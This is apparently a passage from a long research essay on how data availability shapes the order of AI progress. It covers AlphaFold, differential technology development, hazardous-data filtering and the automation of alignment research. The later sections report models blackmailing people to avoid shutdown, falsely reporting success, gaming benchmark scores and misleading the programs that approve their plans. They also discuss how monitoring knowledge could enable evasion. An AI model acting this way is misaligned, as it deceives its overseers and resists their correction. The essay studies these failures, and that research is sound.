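Hao and colleagues found that topics with abundant data attracted a disproportionate share of AI papers, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact were almost unrelated to AI use. Funding is a kind of demand, so this counts in favour of data. But past funding may have paid for the data, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. They also measured where scientists use AI, which isn't the same as where it works well. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers,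 which gives scientists a strong personal incentive to choose topics where it works well.

### Did AlphaFold draw research toward familiar proteins?

A new capability can change which data people collect next. Three 2026 economic studies examined whether AlphaFold 2 moved research toward or away from well-studied proteins. In the table, "follow-up" means another structure of a protein that already has one.

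| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mohnen and Gans | proteins with more and less confident predictions | follow-ups up 64%, no rise in first structures |
| Hill and Stein | proteins without and with an earlier structure | 15–40% more basic research on those without |
| Sun and colleagues | new proteins' share of projects, against the earlier trend | 4.4 percentage points above trend by late 2024 |

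Mohnen and Gans studied about 530,000 proteins before and after AlphaFold's release. Proteins that it predicted confidently from end to end gained 41% more experimental structures than they would have otherwise, and nearly all the extra structures were follow-ups to earlier ones. The first structures that biologists determined were more often of proteins closely related to known ones. AlphaFold tends to be most confident about well-documented families, which might have attracted more research anyway, so the researchers allowed for separate trends in such families.

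*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) looks mainly at research that uses protein structures. It compares previously unsolved proteins with proteins whose structures were already known, because AlphaFold gave biologists little new information about the latter. Papers on the function of the previously unsolved proteins, or on their role in disease, became more common relative to the comparison group. Early drug research on these proteins did not increase, although three years is a short time and drug companies don't publish many of their experiments. The overall rate at which biologists determined structures experimentally also hardly changed. That is compatible with Mohnen and Gans' 41%, because biologists could have shifted from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones without doing more experiments in total.

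The third result is harder to reconcile with the first. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that new proteins' share of structural projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and that the fall stopped after AlphaFold's release. The paper compares the whole field with its own past, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another. If AlphaFold made first structures easier for every protein equally, the comparison between proteins would show no effect. But the comparison with the past would also pick up anything else that changed around 2021. Sun and colleagues found no such change in the trend among papers that did not cite AlphaFold, which suggests that AlphaFold was responsible. This evidence isn't decisive, because researchers who take on an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use and cite AlphaFold.

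Sun and colleagues also propose a condition for AI to push research outward. They compare a project's chance of success with and without the tool:

r = chance of success with AI / chance of success without AI

Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a familiar protein and from 5% to 15% for an unfamiliar one. The chance is multiplied by 1.2 for the familiar protein and by 3 for the unfamiliar one, so unfamiliar proteins become relatively more attractive to researchers. When the multiplier is higher for familiar targets, researchers crowd into areas with plenty of data. This may explain why AlphaFold's effects look more mixed than the clustering that Hao and colleagues found. Most of the AI papers they studied used older methods, which usually need a dataset for each new topic, whereas AlphaFold makes predictions for proteins that nobody has examined.

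The experiments biologists choose now will supply training data for later models. Mohnen and Gans found that biologists were determining more structures of proteins bound to other molecules and of alternative shapes of the same protein, but fewer from new families or with new folds. Models that predict drug binding are short of structures of bound proteins. Later models may therefore improve faster on drug binding than on proteins from unfamiliar families, partly because an earlier AI system changed what biologists measured.

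### How much does data matter apart from demand?

The most informative cases are those where a capability has plenty of data but little demand, or the reverse. Protein structure prediction had a rich archive of data but little immediate commercial demand. It still advanced before drug binding prediction and household robots, which have strong demand but less suitable data. That order fits the data explanation better, though drug binding and robotics also involve physical difficulties that protein structure prediction doesn't.

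The facial recognition study avoids that problem by comparing firms that do the same task, and it finds a moderate separate effect of data. Any police contract came with growth of 5.8 products, and extra footage added another 1.9. The study covers only one industry, and all the firms already had some data. The effect could be much larger where by-product data provide enough examples and there would otherwise be almost none, as with protein structures.

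Demand probably matters more now than it did when AI depended mostly on existing text and recordings. Developers can spend $30 million on examples of a profitable office skill and have them within months, so a lack of records no longer delays such a skill for long. Collecting examples takes longer when each one requires a laboratory experiment or years of waiting for a result. For skills with few paying customers, the order still depends largely on what people happen to have recorded, or on whether a government, charity or university pays for the missing data.

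## Could supplying or withholding data change the order?

A government or charity that pays for missing data also influences which capabilities arrive first. Doing this deliberately, so that protective technologies come before dangerous ones, is usually called differential development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the weapon copies itself. People have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and sometimes over their order. In biology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.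 He counted technologies as neutral if they help attack and defence equally.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, made this a principle for research funders and regulators, who would consider how technologies affect one another's risks and adjust their relative timing. Their precedent is clean energy, which governments have favoured because it replaces more harmful technologies. The practice may be much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China who developed and taught defensive warfare, hoping to make it impractical for states to attack one another.

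### A nine-month head start

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply the idea to AI. They want some tools sooner, including forecasting systems, automated negotiators, monitoring for new pandemics and automated safety research. They set aside better learning algorithms, which are usually too general to favour one application. Data can be much more specific. A funder could collect records of bad decisions to train an AI adviser, or the working notes of researchers in a neglected field. It could also pay for a good way to score performance on a task, ideally a task where training for a high score does little to improve other capabilities.

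They expect such efforts to gain only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable tools, but perhaps many months or even years for tools that the market neglects. These are guesses, not estimates of any particular dataset's effect. They mainly argue that a small gain can matter a great deal if it changes which capability comes first.

Suppose a protective tool is due in month 24 and the danger it addresses in month 18. A new dataset brings the tool forward by a months, but the same data may also bring the danger forward, by s months. The tool arrives first if

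24 − a < 18 − s, or a − s > 6

If the dataset saves nine months, the tool is ready in month 15, and the order reverses only if the danger speeds up by less than three months. If the danger speeds up by four months, it arrives in month 14, a month before the tool. People are then exposed for one month instead of the original six, but they also have four months less to prepare in other ways.

Nobody knows such dates exactly. If the danger were equally likely to arrive at any time between months 12 and 24, the chances would be:

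| | Tool ready | Danger arrives | Chance that the tool is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dataset | month 24 | months 12–24 | 0% |
| Dataset, danger unaffected | month 15 | months 12–24 | 75% |
| Dataset, danger two months sooner | month 15 | months 10–22 | 58% |
| Dataset, danger six months sooner | month 15 | months 6–18 | 25% |

When the dates are uncertain, a three-month speed-up of the dangerous capability is no longer a sharp limit. Each month that its developers save by using the data lowers the chance of success by about eight percentage points.

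A finished tool also protects nobody until people use it. If hospitals needed four months to install this one, they would have it in month 19, a month after the danger is expected to arrive. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore also recommend working on user interfaces and preparing institutions to adopt tools quickly.

### Paying for data: OpenBind

Bostrom's list of technologies to promote included antiviral drugs, and a British programme called OpenBind is now producing data that could help researchers design them. It uses automated chemistry and X-ray crystallography to record how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, the kind of data the Protein Data Bank lacks. According to Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium*, the British government is providing up to £8 million, and OpenBind aims to produce more than 500,000 structures in five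 years.

That would be £16 a structure, compared with the $100,000 or more that Mohnen and Gans give for determining a protein structure by experiment. Repeating an experiment with a new molecule and a familiar protein is far cheaper than starting with an unfamiliar protein. Even so, £8 million can hardly cover the whole cost. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) describes the government's money as support for the foundation phase.

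The first release, in May 2026, followed seven months of data collection. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model* reports that the release contains structures of 699 compounds bound to one protein from enterovirus A71, and measurements of binding strength for 601 of them. This is one of the largest public datasets for a single protein, but it amounts to about 100 structures a month, and the five-year target requires an average of more than 8,000. Colbert reports another 717 structures in August, for the enzyme FatA and for enzymes from the dengue and Zika viruses. A new laboratory process usually speeds up after its first months, but OpenBind's would have to become about 80 times faster than it was in those seven months to reach the required average.

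So far there is little evidence that these data have made models better. OpenBind-0, the model released in August, learned from the PDB, and the new structures served mainly to test it. One clear improvement came from a method that needs no new data. It steers the model toward chemically possible shapes during prediction, which raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically plausible from 48% to 61%. The best reason to expect more from OpenBind's data is still the drug companies' experiment, in which about 20,000 private structures considerably improved an existing model.

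OpenBind also shows how hard it is to label a dataset as protective. Its data could help researchers develop antiviral drugs, cancer drugs and enzymes that break down plastic. But a model that predicts how molecules bind to human proteins could also help someone find a poison. The UK government is nevertheless expanding its spending on this kind of science. Its *AI for Science Strategy* allocates up to £137 million, beginning with research on new drugs and treatments.

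### Leaving hazardous data out

Withholding data is meant to delay the danger. In the example, if developers could delay it by three months, to month 21, a dataset would have to bring the tool forward by only a little more than three months for the tool to arrive first, provided the dataset didn't also bring the danger forward.

The most studied method of withholding data is to filter the pretraining data with an automatic classifier that removes text on a hazardous subject. Developers more often add safeguards after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The model still has the knowledge, however, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away.

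In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by pretraining language models without text on hazardous biology. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarizes this and other work as showing that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more training than undoing safeguards that developers add later. But O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a filter offers less protection when a model can search for documents.

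Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging because larger models can learn a skill from fewer examples, so they might have learned it from whatever the filter missed. However, the leading models are far larger than any of those tested.

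*DETER* (2026) adds a second measure, which its researchers call suppression. While the model learns normally from most of its data, the training procedure also pushes it away from learning a chosen subject. To measure how durable the effect is, they calculated

relative durability = text needed to restore the knowledge / text needed after filtering alone

A value of 2 would mean that someone needs twice as much text on the subject to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. In a small model, suppression made the knowledge harder to restore even without filtering, but combining the two did much less damage to the model's general ability than suppression alone. The experiments used ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous subjects, and the largest model had about a billion parameters. *DETER* acknowledges that the results may not carry over to those subjects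 or to bigger models.

Developers of biological models have also left data out. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This gives only partial protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites work in which further training on the excluded genomes improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities, which can be used for benefit or harm. Nobody knows how much the original exclusion achieved, because there is no version of Evo 2 trained from the start on the full data to compare it with.

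Those genomes are public, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can add them back. In 2026 biosecurity researchers proposed tiered access to biological data, in which most data would stay open but only vetted users could obtain the most hazardous kinds. Such rules can do little about data that thousands of people have already downloaded. They are better suited to results from future experiments, which an outsider would have to reproduce at great expense.

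Developers can also offer different levels of access to the models themselves. According to Rathi and Radford, a developer could restore filtered content to a model fairly cheaply without retraining it from scratch, though doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker. Another method trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in a small group of its parameters, which the developer deletes from the public version. With either method, vaccine researchers could use the full model while everyone else gets the restricted one. Tiered access matters for the timing argument because filtering virology out of every model delays vaccines as well as weapons.

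### Would general models catch up anyway?

A specialised dataset may give a tool only a brief lead before a larger general model can do the same job without it. Deep learning replaced the specialised translation programs of the past, for instance. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that most advantages will be temporary but argues that a temporary advantage can be enough if it comes at a critical time. Mathematics gives a rough idea of how long a lead might last. AlphaProof, which used specialised data, reached silver-medal level at the olympiad a year before a general model reached gold. In the example, a year would be more than enough for the tool to arrive before the danger.

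General progress does make some kinds of data selection less important. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, given enough computing power, unfiltered web text eventually beats text that passed a quality filter. But it projects that this could take up to about 10^30 operations, over 10,000 times what Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. The experiments also concern general quality, and leaving the web unfiltered won't supply a skill that is missing from it altogether.

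A subsidy could also have no effect if companies were about to buy the same data, because a charity that pays for the data would only save them money. Forethought therefore suggests choosing tools with few paying customers, or data that take a long time to produce regardless of spending, such as the results of biological experiments. OpenBind clearly meets the second condition. It meets the first less well, because drug companies already hold similar structures and are jointly training models on them. In this case, public money mainly makes the results available to everyone.

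Some people who worry about AI also object that any useful dataset speeds up AI as a whole. How much it does so depends on the tool the data helps build. A better automated negotiator would do little for AI research, while a system that automates safety research might well help with other AI research. Forethought would count that as a drawback, to weigh against the benefit of having the tool sooner.

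### If AI needed fewer examples

Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, according to Forethought. In its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that this gap could close once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. They could look for learning methods that need no more examples than people do, which the human brain shows is possible. They might find a better training algorithm, or a way for a model to build up skills while it works without changing its parameters.

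Collecting data would then be quick. The essay imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which gives

1,000 × 4 months ≈ 330 years of experience

If that were enough to learn any job, a dataset that took years to assemble would give a tool a head start of only about four months. Tom Davidson of Forethought made much the same case to Transformer, saying of the data shortage, "The market economy will find a way."

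Reed (2026) replies in *The Goodhart Singularity* that efficient learning doesn't help when there is nothing to learn from. For most tasks, he argues, the web has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. To show how much AI's progress in programming has depended on records of the work, he guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for it. He also doubts that an AI system could invent a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

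Forethought responds that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. The transformer, for example, came from work on language and now also handles images and robot control. This is good evidence that a method can spread, but each field still needed its own data. Reed's argument is weaker for tasks that AI companies can record easily, including AI research itself. However, Transformer reports his view that recording projects would take longer than their planners expect, because the first recordings would not work and someone would have to learn how to use them.

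The two sides disagree less about the period before AI research is automated, which matters most for differential development. Forethought considers it plausible that a shortage of data will significantly delay that automation, and it expects more efficient learning methods only afterward. A dataset that helps people build a protective tool sooner during this period is valuable even if Davidson is right about what happens later.

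More efficient learning would also make datasets cheaper before it made them unnecessary. If models could learn from 1,000 examples instead of 100,000, the $30 million dataset in the previous section would cost $300,000, which many more charities could afford.

If models could learn from fewer examples, withholding data would lose more of its effect than supplying it. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 documents on a hazardous subject and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 1,000 are too few for a model that needs 100,000 examples to learn the subject, but enough for one that needs 1,000. The filter would have to catch more than 99% of the documents to stop the second model.

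### Copying from another model's answers

Even a perfect filter limits only the models of the developer who uses it. Other developers can still get the missing skills by training on the outputs of an unfiltered model, which is called distillation. The publication Transformer reports that distillation can help a small company as much as having several times its own computing power. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, illicitly distilled its models.

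Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability in months 18, 19 and 20. If the first two filter their training data and this delays them by a year, the capability still arrives in month 20, only two months later than it would have otherwise. If the third developer then sells access to its model, the other developers' customers can use it, and new developers can train on its answers. Filtering by a few companies therefore gains little time unless the companies that don't filter are far behind.

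The same logic helps anyone who supplies data. Only one developer has to use a dataset for the protective tool to exist, and distillation can then spread the skill to models whose developers didn't use it. Forethought gives this as a reason to focus on speeding up good applications. One organisation can speed up a tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a technology usually requires many competitors to cooperate, and those who benefit from it will resist.

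Copying a model depends on access to its answers. A developer who limits the full version of a biological model to vetted users gives rivals much less to train on, and can watch for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions. This may delay the spread of a capability, though probably not for long if several companies can build it independently.

### Data that help both sides

Supplying safety data can also speed up dangerous capabilities. Documents on how to monitor AI systems could teach a model to do safety research, but they could also teach it how its own monitoring works and how to evade it. Rathi and Radford mention a line of research that would remove such text from pretraining data, including information about honeypots, which are tests that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. A developer who did this would be withholding some of the material that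 a funder of automated safety research would want to supply. Training a separate model for safety research and limiting access to a few people would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because that model would still learn how the monitoring works.

Filters can also serve purposes other than safety. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods for removing hazardous biology from training data could also remove a historical event or a political opinion. Blocking keywords and websites is enough to remove a single event. Removing an opinion takes a more sophisticated classifier, which better language models are making easier to build. Someone who tampers with a public dataset could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Governments that censor the internet already know how to filter text, so safety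 researchers may not be giving them much new. The warning is still a good reason for developers to publish which subjects they remove.

Funders may also misjudge which technologies are protective. Even Bostrom, who introduced the idea of differential technological development, named superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as one of the technologies most worth promoting in 2002. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. Many people who share his concerns now consider superintelligence the greatest danger and want it to come later.

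A funder can check part of its judgement before releasing a dataset. It could train two copies of a model, one with the new data and one without, and test both on the protective task and on a harmless substitute for the dangerous one, as *DETER* did with medicine. If the data improve performance on the substitute nearly as much as on the protective task, releasing them openly is unlikely to reverse the order. The comparison can't predict when either capability will arrive, and a different model might learn something else from the same data. It would still be better evidence about spillover than the description in a grant application.

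## Does a shortage of data hold back the automation of alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the main reason to automate it. If AI speeds up the work of making AI systems more capable, while alignment research still depends on a small number of people, those people may run out of time. Carlsmith names a shortage of data as one possible obstacle, because the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

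### What the work leaves behind

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model lies to its users. She writes a program that gives the model a reason to lie, runs it thousands of times, reads the transcripts, trains the model on new examples and tests it again. She also has to decide whether the question was worth asking, whether her test measures lying, and what the result implies for a more capable model.

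The coding and testing in alignment research leave the same kinds of records as other software work, and AI learned to do them early. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that people still wrote most of Anthropic's alignment research code at the beginning of 2025, but Claude, the company's model, wrote almost all of it by the end of the year. Claude also did most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. Little of this automation seems to have required special collections of alignment data.

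Research judgement leaves far fewer records, since published papers seldom show why researchers dropped an idea. The alignment literature is also small. Carlsmith gives no count, but even a generous guess of 10,000 papers and long essays, at 10,000 words each, comes to 100 million words. The mathematical corpus collected for Qwen2.5-Math is thousands of times larger. The alignment literature may still be enough to teach a model the field's main ideas, because much alignment research borrows from computer science, which has plenty of text.

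Correct verdicts on whether a powerful model is safe are scarcer still. To learn to make these judgments from examples, a system would need many past cases, each with the evidence researchers had at the time and whether the model was in fact safe. Researchers can often find this out for weak models, but there are hardly any verdicts that anyone knows to be correct for models whose work people can no longer follow.

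### When the labels are wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why paying more experts to label examples may not remedy a shortage of data. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them and on which competent judges may disagree. People can still label some fuzzy tasks correctly. They can recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. The problem arises with fuzzy tasks on which people are wrong in a consistent direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the ether carried light waves, so a training set of their judgements would have taught a model that the ether exists.

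Extra labels correct random errors but not shared ones. Suppose each reviewer judges a safety paper correctly 70% of the time, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. A majority of five reviewers is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 98%. But if reviewers are wrong 30% of the time because they all overlook a flaw in 30% of the papers, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many reviewers there are.

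Training on such labels can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent writes 100 flawed papers, 50 with obvious flaws and 50 with subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws but 10% of the subtle ones. They approve 5 papers with obvious flaws and 45 with subtle flaws. If developers then reward the agent for approved papers, it learns to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

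AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite results from impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but they worry about harder tasks and more capable agents.

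A developer eventually has to combine many research results into one judgement: how likely is it that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal? Suppose the developer starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of

3^10 = 59,049

and the probability of scheming is about 0.002%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing. The probability of scheming is then about 5% (a tenth of the original 50%), which is some 3,000 times higher. Every paper could be correct about its own experiment and the developer could still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI model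 write all the papers, because the copies share training data and blind spots.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, as Michelson and Morley's did with the ether. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

### Outcomes that nobody can afford to observe

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Drug developers face a similar problem. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test but could kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict its effects in people. Capabilities researchers usually have a test that is both fairly direct and fairly safe. It is hard to tell in advance whether a research idea is good, but a company can try it and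 see whether the next model scores higher. The equivalent test of an alignment idea would be to build a system far more capable than people and see whether a catastrophe follows.

This data shortage differs from the one that fuzzy tasks cause. The outcome of Griffin's test might be clear to everyone, but researchers lack the data because collecting them could be disastrous. Self-driving cars have a mild form of the same problem, though a developer can learn from a crash and improve the next version.

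Griffin contributed to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the two works are closer to one argument than to two independent ones. Neither reports an experiment, and both concern future systems, but the argument about labels is hard to reject for anyone who accepts its premises.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents without reliable labels. The first is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over, but without correct answers to the harder task, nobody can measure whether it did. The second, called scalable oversight, is to break the task into parts that people can judge better, for instance by having two AI systems debate and a person decide who won. Some parts will still require judgement, and current methods have no good way to combine parts whose errors are related.

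Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason don't improve performance on them. If so, they are short of fuzzy tasks that reward careful thought and for which somebody knows the right answer.

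### Alignment work that resembles ordinary science

How much this matters depends on how much of alignment research is fuzzy in the harmful sense. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | whether a score improves | making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | experiments, predictions and mathematics | showing that a model trained on insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
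| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing | working out how training might produce a system with its own goals |

People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Carlsmith classes a large share of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Researchers can inspect everything inside a model and repeat an experiment in minutes, whereas neuroscientists have very limited access to a living brain.

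Carlsmith would then use automated experimenters to make the conceptual part easier to judge. For example, a developer could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would use the model to work on the same problems, with a method such as debate to help them tell good answers from bad. Since string theorists already know the results, the developer could check which methods work. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests with tasks that only experts can judge. Such tests supply the correct answers that real safety assessments lack, but a method that works in string theory might fail on a question about scheming.

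The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can already do useful experiments. They differ mainly on how cleanly the experiments can be separated from conceptual judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even routine testing involves many small decisions that affect the final assessment, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

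Leike is more optimistic, partly because he sets a lower target. In his view, people don't have to align a superintelligent system themselves. They have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still read and understand such a model's work, because it would be in their own field. He also says that decisions about what is worth researching take up only a very small part of alignment researchers' time. Suppose the share is 5%, and AI does everything else 20 times as fast. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

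1/(0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ 10

This would be an enormous gain even if AI never learned research judgement. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people would have to interpret the results of many more experiments.

If judgement does become the bottleneck, Leike suggests making examples of good research judgement and training on them. Anthropic has used made-to-order data successfully before. Its earlier models sometimes took harmful actions when working as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The company made training examples and tasks aimed at this behaviour, and in its tests the problem fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. But blackmail is easy to recognise. Examples of good research judgement would have to come from researchers who often disagree about which alignment research is good, so this remedy could run into the labelling problem again.

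### Ten failures that can be measured

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a large test of how well AI agents do the most measurable kind of alignment work. They chose ten failures that have public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

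The agents began with a literature survey that other agents had compiled. Each agent then proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their findings and repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them to use benchmark data or to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

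For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the shares. An agent could not neglect any benchmark, because closing 90% of the gap on two and nothing on the third gives zero, while closing half on each gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

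For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model, even on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then took the leading methods for each failure and further tested the one that did best on the unseen benchmark. These methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI system plays out scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. However, when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a single benchmark does not provide enough data on a failure, even if it contains many questions.

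### How fair was the contest with people?

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

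Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of so many noisy scores is partly luck. Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat on the other three. On the four with such an idea, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. The result shows that trying many ideas works well when a computer can score them, but not that the agents had better ideas than the researchers, who might have done just as well with 150 attempts.

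A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, confirmed the suspected cases, so the review may have had the same blind spots.

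Published research appears to have helped the agents. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though there was only one run of each kind. The literature also influenced which methods they tried. In the main experiments, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper. An agent facing a new failure would have no such paper to start from and no benchmark for checking whether its method worked. "Well-characterized" in the paper's title is therefore an important qualification. The blog version reports the same results under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits that qualification.

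### Why 2,400 examples were enough

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is closer to how a company might use automated alignment research, with today's model working on its successor. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. The developers of the open model Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers, 125 times as many. On a Petri audit covering all ten failures, the improved model scored 65%, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

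A few thousand examples can be enough when a model already knows how to behave well and has to learn to do so consistently. For example, a model that flatters its users has read plenty of honest disagreement during pretraining. The main experiment supports this explanation, since 74% of the agents' methods drew on the small models' own outputs, with no stronger model to imitate, and larger training sets did not produce better scores. Teaching a model something it doesn't know takes much more data, as the experiment with the programming language Gleam showed.

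The comparison with other training sets makes the result look better than it is. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already been trained on some alignment data, so the 2,400 examples added to a larger supply. Petri was also the test Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with more than ten failures. Nobody has checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that a shortage of training examples does not hold back work on failures researchers can already measure.

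### Learning from a weaker teacher

An earlier Anthropic experiment took on a problem closer to the core of alignment. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The strong model could simply copy the weak one's mistakes, and the aim is to get it to use what it knows instead. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as

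performance gap recovered = (result − weak model)/(strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, then a method that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000.

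The agents' methods did not always transfer. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they did not get a clear enough signal from the model, and they tried only one way of asking for its preferences.

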